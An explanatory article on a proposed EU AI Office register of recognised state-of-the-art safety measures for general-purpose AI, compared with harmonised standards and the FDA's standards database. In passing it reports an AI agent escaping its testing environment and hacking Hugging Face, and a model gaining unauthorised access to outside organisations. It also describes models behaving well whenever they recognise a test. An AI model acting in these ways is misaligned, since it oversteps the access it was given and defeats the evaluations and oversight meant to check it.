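# Public registers of recognised safety measures for AI systems

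## What a register of AI safety measures is, and why EU law raises the question

A register of AI safety measures is an official list of methods for assessing or reducing the risks that AI models pose. A named body keeps the list up to date. Each entry describes one measure, such as a test of whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, a filter that stops a model from giving dangerous answers, or a way of protecting a model's files from theft. The entry also gives the measure's status and the evidence for it. A recognised measure is one that the body has assessed and accepted for a stated use.

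The European Union has no such register. Its AI Act of 2024 requires the companies behind the most advanced models to use methods that reflect the "state of the art", but nobody has settled which methods those are. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. In April 2026, researchers at Oxford and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art methods. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises their memo.

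### How it differs from registers of models, systems and incidents

In AI policy, "register" more often means a list of models than a list of safety measures. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of the most advanced general-purpose models and keep it current. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues want national governments to run model registries that collect more information, including each model's size, the computing power used to train it, the origin of its training data and the results of any evaluations. They would keep mandatory standards out of the registry. A reader could therefore learn which evaluations a developer ran and how the model scored, but not whether those evaluations were worth running, which is the judgement a register of measures records.

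The AI Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems. A system is a product built around a model, such as software that ranks job applicants. Each entry identifies the product, its purpose and the company responsible for it.

Incident databases record what went wrong. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, check such databases for serious incidents and report their own to the AI Office. They have two days to report if their model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The final report must include a root-cause analysis that covers any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. This analysis would be good evidence for or against an entry in a register of measures, but an incident database contains no information about a method that has never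 failed.

### Who must manage systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act singles out models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code names four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

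A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the Act's requirements for a provider whose model poses systemic risk. The provider must assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. It must also evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

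It is unclear how many companies this covers. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who drafted the safety part of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models over the threshold at about 33 and saw a discrepancy with the drafters' figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one company can have several models over the threshold. But the drafters themselves cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years, so Prović's concern is reasonable.

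A company can't be sure what duties this general require, but detailed ones would soon be out of date. Prović explains that European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but they can take years, so the Code fills the gap in the meantime. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers systemic risk. Following the chapter helps a provider demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but it is not conclusive evidence.

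The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the 21 probably have no model near the threshold, so they do not have to apply the safety chapter. xAI has signed only that chapter. Meta declined to sign, citing concerns that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The "state of the art" standard still applies to it, because the phrase is in Article 55 itself.

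The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them, through the AI Office, only since 2 August 2026. Under the powers listed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office also has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently met for the first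 time when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but on 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the Euronews story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office considered the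 documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. An official who judges a company's account of its evaluations insufficient needs some idea of what a sufficient evaluation is.

### Best practice, the state of the art, and who decides

The Code has three terms for how good a method must be, and Samwald and colleagues define each in a glossary. Best practice is what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way, at the time, to assess and reduce those risks. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An appropriate measure is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and it may come from best practice, the state of the art, or something even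 more innovative.

On this definition, best practice is a question of fact. If there are only 5 to 15 providers, an official could ask each of them which methods it accepts and have an answer within weeks. The answer might be poor, because if every provider settles on a cheap test and regards it as the best available, that test is best practice.

A survey of providers cannot identify the state of the art, because it lies beyond what providers accept, and the definition names nobody else whose view counts. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), whose memo proposes the register, point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify, how to decide between competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. Read literally, the definition also means that a method stops being the state of the art once all providers accept it as the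 best, because it has then become best practice. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted companies to drop a good test because it had become widely accepted. It makes more sense to treat the state of the art as a minimum standard that rises over time, which means somebody has to decide what the current minimum is.

Several of the Code's central duties depend on the answer. Providers that sign the chapter commit to:

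- a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, the company's own document on how it assesses systemic risks, which level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as capabilities grow (Measure 1.1), with updates that keep it "at least state-of-the-art" (Measure 1.3);
- model evaluations that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.2);
- risk modelling of the same standard, which means working out the pathways by which a model could cause harm (Measure 3.3), and equally advanced methods for estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4).

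Providers also have to notice when the state of the art advances. Under the Code, for example, they must update the Model Report, the safety file they send to the AI Office for each model, if a material improvement in evaluation methods seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable.

Prović writes that companies must implement state-of-the-art mitigations but that the Code does not specify which ones. The final text of Measure 5.1 uses a looser word, calling for "appropriate" mitigations, and gives examples such as filtering the training data or limiting access to vetted users. The difference may be small, because a recital adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code comes close to a list only on security, where an appendix sets out particular protections and a provider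 that departs from one must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective.

For everything else, the Code relies on record-keeping. Under Measure 10.1, signatories record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method whenever they rely on one to meet the Code. They give these justifications to the AI Office on request, and need not keep them in one place until then. The AI Office could in principle collect and compare the justifications from every signatory, but a rival provider or university researcher could not. The summaries that providers publish leave out sensitive details.

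In their statement, the drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as circumstances change. Two European Commission reports now provide some guidance, though neither lists evaluation methods. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist. That commitment was probably one of the easier ones to clarify, since the report could draw on best practices from other safety-critical industries. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a separate workshop report, covers the qualifications and independence of the people who evaluate a model.

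### Two evaluations of the same risk

Suppose two providers are each about to release a model and have to find out whether the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The first provider runs a human uplift study. It recruits novices, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compares how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in task. The second provider tests every new version of its model on a large set of automated questions and tasks, and hires specialists to attack the safeguards.

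Measure 3.2 lists both approaches as examples. Each company calls its own method state of the art and records its reasons under Measure 10.1. The first company argues that only a study with people measures the danger that matters. The second argues that such a study takes months and that the model will have changed by the end.

These two providers disagree about what to accept, so their positions don't help. The Code's quality standard for evaluations helps a little more. An evaluation should have internal validity (accurate results within the test setting) and external validity (results that carry over outside it), and other researchers should be able to reproduce it. The uplift study probably has better external validity and the automated tests are probably easier to reproduce, but the Code has no rule for weighing one against the other.

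The choice of method can also change the result. A model may score close to a specialist on automated questions but give novices little help, so it could look dangerous under one method and safe under the other. One company might then release its model with much lighter safeguards than its competitor, more because their tests differ than because their models do. The AI Office can ask both companies for their reasons, evaluate the models itself or consult the Scientific Panel. But neither the AI Office nor the next company choosing between the methods has a list in which to look them up.

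## The proposal for a register run by the EU AI Office

The memo proposing the register appeared on 29 April 2026. It has 17 authors, including Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. According to The Future Society, they discussed an early version in October 2025 with experts on AI and other high-risk fields. The register, the last of their five recommendations, depends on a test for which measures belong on it and a procedure for applying that test.

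### Why a regulator would keep the list

The best argument for having the AI Office run the register is that the Office will have to make these judgements anyway when it enforces the Act. If it published them, instead of making them case by case in private exchanges with each provider, companies would know what the Office expects before they spend money on an evaluation. The Office would also find it harder to accept a measure from one company after refusing it from another.

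The Office also sees more than anyone else because signatories send it their Model Reports almost without redactions. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires each report to explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Trade secrets limit this advantage, because the Office has to protect them and can't simply copy a good method from a company's report into a public list.

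Eder, Oueslati and colleagues also want the register to inform researchers and civil society about what counts as state of the art. Providers can already learn this through the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that signed the Code.

### Who determines the state of the art

In the Code, best practice is whatever providers accept as best, and the state of the art goes beyond it. Eder and colleagues infer that acceptance by providers can't make a measure state of the art, so they look to the wider expert community, including scholars, civil society groups and independent experts. In their view, anyone can advance the state of the art if their claim to have done so is robust. Peer review could establish that, as could reproduction by an independent team or expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements.

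The inference correctly rules out a vote among providers, but the definition would fit a decision by a standards body just as well. A recital of the Code offers better support. It says that if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, the innovation advances the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption". The recital does not require competitors to have accepted the method.

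The Commission has used "state of the art" differently elsewhere. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks and countermeasures, quotes the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, which defines the state of the art as what "is accepted as good practice in technology", on the basis of consolidated findings. Much of what the Code calls best practice would meet that definition. Eder and colleagues probably have the better reading for signatories, because the Code's own glossary governs the Code. The definition in the request could still matter for a company that has not signed, such as Meta.

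Experts also disagree, and under the proposed procedure the AI Office decides between them. The claim about the expert community is therefore mostly about which reasons the Office may act on. It could act on evidence that outsiders have checked, but five companies using a method would not be enough. Outsiders often can't check anything without access to the provider's model. The Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access, but each signatory sets the criteria for choosing them.

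### Availability

To qualify, a measure must first be available, meaning that providers can adopt it. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs meets this requirement because providers already do it. Many of the measures in the Code probably would too. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares companies' documents with a draft of the Code and provides relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures it covers.

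A mathematical guarantee that a model will never help to build a weapon is not yet feasible. The Code includes "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety mitigations, but no provider appears to have produced one that covers everything a frontier model might do. The 2024 catalogue labels some of its countermeasures "Experimental". A register could give the same label to promising methods that providers can't yet use, so that researchers would know where to direct their effort.

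A method that works but belongs to a single company is harder for the register to handle. Eder and colleagues would accept partial disclosure where full publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective. A company could then win recognition for its own method while disclosing too little for rivals to copy it, leaving them with a standard they could not meet. To prevent this, the Office would have to require enough detail for another competent team to build an equivalent.

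### Proportionality

A proportionate measure offers the best available trade-off between effectiveness and burden. When a risk is high or uncertain, Eder and colleagues would accept a stricter and more burdensome measure, in line with the precautionary principle. Proportionality is an established principle of EU law that limits what a regulator may demand.

Ten weeks before the memo, the journal *Science* published a detailed attempt to apply the principle to AI evaluations, by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, although they wrote in a personal capacity. They divide the legal test into three parts:

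- An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance. A test on which every model gets full marks is no longer sensitive.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, and also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
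- It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information.

Mougan and colleagues apply this to one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three evaluations. HonestCyberEval gives the model the pieces of code in which researchers have planted flaws. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of this kind, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to security professionals' working conditions and covers more kinds of task, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically more reliable, but it appears to cost the most.

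All three pass because each provides a level of information that the other two can't provide at a lower cost. They lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. A test would fail if it showed the model the flawed code, as HonestCyberEval does, but cost as much as CyberGym.

The criterion thus rules out wasteful measures but leaves a choice among the rest. An entry that only listed all three tests as "recognised" would not much help a provider choose between them. It would also need to give an order of use. Mougan and colleagues, for example, suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to a more intensive one if the model does well. The starting point would differ between models. Now that an OpenAI agent has hacked Hugging Face, for instance, the Office would learn very little from a cheap screening test of OpenAI's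 next model.

Mougan and colleagues compare the three tests in words, without scoring information or putting a figure on cost. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a method for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective, or how much information is the minimum. EU courts allow regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments, but for now the Office would still be making judgement calls, and a company that lost the argument could fairly ask how the Office had weighed the evidence.

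Including cost in the definition of "state of the art" is also odd, because the most informative test in the world could fail the criterion for being too expensive for what it added. Eder and colleagues include cost because the Code makes the state of the art a minimum for evaluations, so without some limit every provider might have to run the most expensive test in existence. But Mougan and colleagues point out that burden depends on the size of the provider, and a single listing can't vary from company to company. It would probably be cleaner to judge a method on its merits, record its cost, and decide separately who has to use it.

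### Verifiability

The last criterion requires that someone other than the provider be able to check the claims made for a measure. Eder and colleagues ask for clear documentation of the method and reproducible results from any tests.

*Position* (2026), a paper on which safety claims outside testers can verify, gives Singapore's AI Verify as an example that they can. AI Verify consists of tests and a questionnaire for companies that deploy AI. The tests cover several areas, including bias and how robustly a system handles specified inputs, and a third party can repeat them without seeing inside the model.

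Claims that a model lacks some dangerous property are much harder to verify. Suppose a provider trains its model not to sabotage its operators' work and then reports that the model has no tendency to do so. Even if a thousand tests find no sabotage, the report could be false, because the model may behave well whenever it recognises a test.

A strict version of this criterion could therefore lead the register to cover some risks better than others. Outsiders can attack a filter against biological or cyber misuse and count how often they get through. Measures against loss of control more often rest on claims that something is absent, so the register might have many entries for misuse and few for loss of control. Readers could conclude that loss of control needs less work. One partial remedy is to recognise a narrower claim that outsiders can check, for instance that a monitoring system catches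 a stated share of planted sabotage attempts.

### From a gap in knowledge to a listed measure

Eder and colleagues propose a three-step procedure of monitoring, evidence sharing, and assessment. It could apply to the earlier example of two providers that test for biological-weapons risk, one with a study of novices and the other with automated tasks.

Monitoring means looking for risks that existing measures handle badly or not at all. The gap here is that nobody knows how well the automated scores predict what novices can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* already provides some of this monitoring. It lists unsolved problems and who is best placed to tackle them, and has an online repository that is meant to stay current. The AI Office also monitors the field. In November 2026 it presented a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory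 Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also co-wrote the memo.

Anyone who can fill the gap then sends evidence to the Office and, where appropriate, shares it more widely. For example, a university team might run both kinds of test on the same models and report how well the results of the cheap one predict those of the expensive one.

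The AI Office assesses the submission against the three criteria, with the Scientific Panel's help where necessary, and announces any change. In this case it would probably recognise both methods for different uses, perhaps the automated tasks for routine checks on each new version and the study with novices for a model whose scores have risen sharply. Neither company would get exactly what it had argued for, but both companies and any new competitor would know what to do next time.

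The five recommendations are meant to make this procedure work. The AI Office should:

1. issue guidance on how to assess the state of the art, for example how to judge whether a measure is effective;
2. create secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence;
3. give the Scientific Panel a formal role, so that it can deliver opinions on contested or high-impact claims;
4. regularly collect the views of existing networks, including leading researchers, national AI safety and security institutes, and the Network of Evaluators;
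5. establish and maintain the register, with tiered access for sensitive details.

The guidance could take effect before any register existed. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code's safety chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with" the Office's guidance on the Act, so the Office could clarify what it expects without amending the Code. The Network of Evaluators is already active, and its workshops led to the *Science* paper. Providers can send Model Reports confidentially, and the law requires a secure interface for the Panel's alerts, but neither channel serves others, such as a university laboratory with a new test.

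Staffing is the obvious constraint. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Judging competing research claims would add a new task to the Office's existing ones. A register might save work later if it spared officials from repeating the same argument with each provider, but the Office would have to build it first.

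### What an entry would contain

Eder and colleagues describe the register as an overview of current state-of-the-art measures, so each entry has a status field. Their criteria imply further fields: a description of the method and the conditions in which providers can use it (availability), its cost (proportionality), and the evidence for it (verifiability). The other fields in the table below are illustrative, as is any content that goes beyond the Code.

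The example entry is about encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training. The Code calls them parameters. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The entry combines the three points on encryption and secure computing in Appendix 4.2 of the Code, which covers models whose weights the provider has not released.

| Field | Entry: encryption of unreleased model weights | Basis for the field |
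|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Theft or leak of the weights, after which an attacker could run the model without safeguards | Illustration |
| Objective | Prevent unauthorised access to the weights in transit, in storage and in use | Illustration |
| Method | Encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security. Keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects them. Decrypt only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents. As appropriate, run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that shields the weights and can prove that it is genuine. | Memo: availability |
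| Conditions of use | Applies until the provider makes the weights public or securely deletes them. Does not apply if a model with downloadable weights is more capable. Providers may phase protections in as capabilities grow, or use an alternative that meets the same objective. | Memo: availability |
| Evidence | Public analysis of the cipher; an independent security review; results from hired attackers who tried to obtain the keys or weights | Memo: verifiability |
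| Cost | Probably low for storage and transit. Higher for trusted execution, which needs suitable hardware wherever the model runs. Providers to supply figures. | Memo: proportionality |
| Known limits | Does not stop an employee who misuses legitimate access, or a customer who misuses the model. A flaw in the cipher or the hardware could defeat it. | Illustration |
| Status | Storage and transit: best practice. Trusted execution: state of the art. | Memo: purpose of the register |
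| Review date | In 12 months, or at once if somebody publishes a serious attack on the cipher or hardware | Illustration |
| Submitter and conflicts of interest | AI Office, from Appendix 4.2; no commercial interest. Tests by chip makers or cloud companies carry a note of their interest. | Illustration |

The status field is the hardest to fill in. The Code requires "adequate" security, a different standard from the one for evaluations. Most providers probably encrypt stored weights already, so encrypting them is best practice under the Code's definitions. A register limited to the state of the art would omit this measure, and a new company would find the advanced protection listed without the basic one. Listing both and labelling the status of each would be more useful.

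Appendix 4.2 gives a provider fairly precise instructions, but no test results that show how much harder following them makes it to steal a model's weights. The Code does specify the attackers that a signatory's security must address. They are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. An entry could record whether a hired team with that budget had managed to get the weights out.

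The phrase "as appropriate" would also need replacing. The Code applies it to trusted execution, and a company could read it as permission to leave out this protection. A good entry would specify when it becomes necessary, for example once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability.

A shared entry can't include everything a provider needs to know. For example, the risk that remains after encryption depends on what the model can do and who wants to steal it, so each provider has to assess that risk itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that each developer keep an internal risk register that lists each risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, indicators to watch and an action plan.

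### What the Scientific Panel can do

The Commission appointed the Panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Panel can't decide what the state of the art is. Its legal task is to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, "in particular" by helping to develop evaluation methods, advising on which models pose systemic risk, and alerting the Office to such risks. "In particular" leaves the list open, so the Panel could probably give an opinion on a measure such as encryption without a change in the law. The Commission counts technical mitigations and providers' cybersecurity among the members' areas of expertise.

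The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the Panel's working rules. For each task the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Members can also take up tasks on their own initiative, so they could question an entry without a request from the Office. They would not be paid for this, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the Office has requested. If at least three members want a hearing with companies or other stakeholders, the chair can ask for one, and the hearing's conclusions are public. The Panel's opinions are also public, except where they would reveal confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests.

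The Panel can also ask a provider for information if a third of its members back the rapporteur's request, which is 20 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse. If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and contributors see the documents. The documents could be enough to settle whether a company's secret method works, but the rest of the Panel would have to trust those three members.

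A simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members, can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a particular model may pose a concrete risk at Union level. The Office again has two weeks to use its enforcement powers or close the alert. If the model relied on a recognised measure, the alert could also prompt the Office to review that measure's entry. Individual members may also evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

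Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. Several members have a stake in ideas they might have to judge. Samwald, Bengio and Anderljung held leading roles in drafting the safety chapter, Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-wrote the memo, and José Hernández-Orallo and Mario Fritz co-wrote the *Science* paper. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks. But someone who helped design a test should probably not lead the opinion on whether to recognise it.

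### Responses so far

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any provider appears to have responded publicly to the proposal, nor does any critic appear to have published a reply.

Some of the Commission's work resembles parts of the proposal. Its October report interprets one of the safety chapter's ten commitments but does not give the guidance the memo asks for on how to assess the state of the art. On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also promoted the *Science* paper, in Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), as the work of the AI Office and the Commission's own research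 centre. That suggests some official sympathy for the proportionality criterion, but none of this commits the Office to a register.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), which predates the memo, describes "state of the art" as vague to the point of being circular, because it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. A register could be circular in the same way. If the Office lists a measure because it is state of the art, and providers treat it as state of the art because the Office has listed it, the list could gradually diverge from the research without anyone noticing. The verifiability criterion partly addresses this, because outsiders could dispute the evidence behind an entry.

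The 2023 paper also expresses doubt that the state of the art gives a principled basis for deciding how much risk management is enough. A register would not change that, because a provider could use every recognised measure and still have a model too dangerous to release. Under the Code, the provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office.

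## The case for relying on recognised standards instead

The EU settles most technical questions about lifts, toys and machinery through standards rather than a register of measures. A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or tests, such as how to check whether small parts come off a toy. Standards bodies write these documents, and the Commission publishes a list of the ones it accepts. The AI Act allows the same approach for general-purpose models. The Commission could ask for a standard on managing systemic risk, and the AI Office would then only have to enforce it.

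CEN and CENELEC are the obvious bodies to write the standard, as two private organisations that already write AI standards together. Their members are 34 national standardisation bodies, according to Euronews (2025).

### What standards bodies offer

Under the register proposal, the AI Office would write the guidance, choose the entries and enforce the law against companies that had used something else. A company that disputed an entry would be arguing with its own supervisor. Standard-setting divides these jobs among different groups. Experts who join through their national bodies write the text, outsiders can comment on the draft, the national bodies vote, and the Commission then decides whether to accept the result.

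CEN and CENELEC work by consensus, which in standards work means that no important group maintains a serious objection. The two providers with rival tests for biological-weapons risk would have to agree with each other, and with the academics and consumer groups on the committee, on when each test is enough. The resulting standard would probably be practicable, and the companies that helped write it would find it hard to dispute later. But their agreement would not show that either test works. Without good evidence, a committee can agree on a weak test as easily as on a strong one, and probably more easily if the weak test is cheaper.

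Standards can also apply across borders. A provider that sells one model worldwide would like to evaluate it once, and CEN can adopt an international standard in full under its agreements with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This has already failed once for AI, with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. The European Commission considered whether it could serve as the AI Act's standard for quality management, which covers a company's internal procedures for making sure its products comply. The Commission rejected the idea because ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act have different concepts of risk and different aims, so Europe wrote its own standard.

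Anyone can comment during the procedure's public enquiry, but the earlier stages are hard to follow. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub writes that people used to need insider access to meetings, or fragments of minutes and draft work programmes, to get a clear picture. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the AI committee. It took the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied in February 2026 that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of the committee's experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

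Outsiders can't easily check that figure, because the committee's list of members doesn't give their employers. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. A large company can pay several employees to attend meetings for years, but the Commission itself says the length of the process and the cost of taking part are difficulties for groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The EU does subsidise these groups. For example, the consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards.

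The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The proposed register could be more transparent than those bodies because the Scientific Panel's declarations of interest are public.

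### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explain how a standard gets onto the EU's list:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. It sent the first one for AI in 2023 and an amended version in 2025.
2. A committee drafts the standard. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Seven Commission officials, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance, can attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft or vote.
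3. The draft goes out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the finished text against a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests should be reproducible.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, where EU laws appear. The reference identifies the standard but does not reproduce its text.
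6. A member state or the European Parliament can later object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

Listing a standard in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity. Whoever follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the listed standard on quality management, an inspector who thinks its procedures are inadequate must show why they break the law. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so it would not help this company if the software discriminated against women. An annex to each listed standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

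The Code of Practice doesn't give providers the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does, and an entry in the proposed register wouldn't either unless the law changed. An entry would carry whatever weight the AI Office chose to give it, so a provider's lawyers would have a strong reason to prefer a standard.

The legal effect has a drawback for safety. A listed standard might prescribe a particular test for dangerous capabilities, and newer models might learn to recognise the test and behave well during it. Providers could still use the test, and the AI Office would have to prove in each case that it was no longer good enough, at least until the Commission withdrew the reference. If a register entry had no legal force, officials could change it much faster, and less would depend on it in the meantime.

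### A record in the American database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public standards database that is closer to the proposed register. A 1997 law allows the agency to recognise all or part of a standard. The database now covers more than a thousand standards, on subjects from electrical safety to sterilisation.

The FDA does not write these standards, although its staff sit on many of the committees that do. Its specialists decide whether a finished standard is useful for reviewing devices. Anyone can propose a standard for recognition, and the agency must answer within 60 days and give its reasons. The manufacturer of a new device can then submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the device meets the recognised version of the standard. The declaration can replace some of the test data that the FDA would otherwise want.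 The FDA still decides whether the device may go on sale, and the manufacturer can choose to prove its case in another way.

The record for ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, shows how the agency handles a change of edition:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Standard | ISO 14971, third edition (2019), on applying risk management to medical devices |
| Recognition number | 5-125 |
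| Date of entry | December 2019 |
| Extent of recognition | Complete |
| Edition replaced | Second edition (2007), recognition number 5-40 |
| Transition | The FDA accepted declarations to the 2007 edition until 25 December 2022 |
| Status of the old edition after that date | No longer accepted for new declarations |

For three years, manufacturers could use either edition, so nobody had to redo a nearly finished application because a new one came out. When the FDA disagrees with part of a standard, for example because a clause conflicts with its own guidance, it recognises the rest and records which parts it excluded and why.

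A register of AI safety measures could copy most of this. Partial recognition would suit a test that works for cyberattack but not for biology, and with an end date, providers would know when to stop using an old method. Three years would be far too long, though, because a provider may release several generations of models in that time, and the AI Office may learn nothing about the last generation from a test that was hard for the first.

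The FDA's records contain little about whether a standard works. The agency normally justifies recognition with a stock sentence about scientific and technical merit or support for existing policy. The records have no field for test results or known limits, both of which the worked entry on model weights included. Device makers can perhaps do without this information, because the standards often codify decades of engineering and the FDA reviews many of the devices anyway. But methods for testing frontier models are only a few years old, and the AI Office does not approve a model before it goes on sale.

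### Listed standards as part of EU law

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have changed the status of the standards on the European list. In the first, James Elliott Construction (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had cracked the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. Their contract referred to a European standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written. The Court answered that it could, because a listed standard has legal effects and so forms part of EU law.

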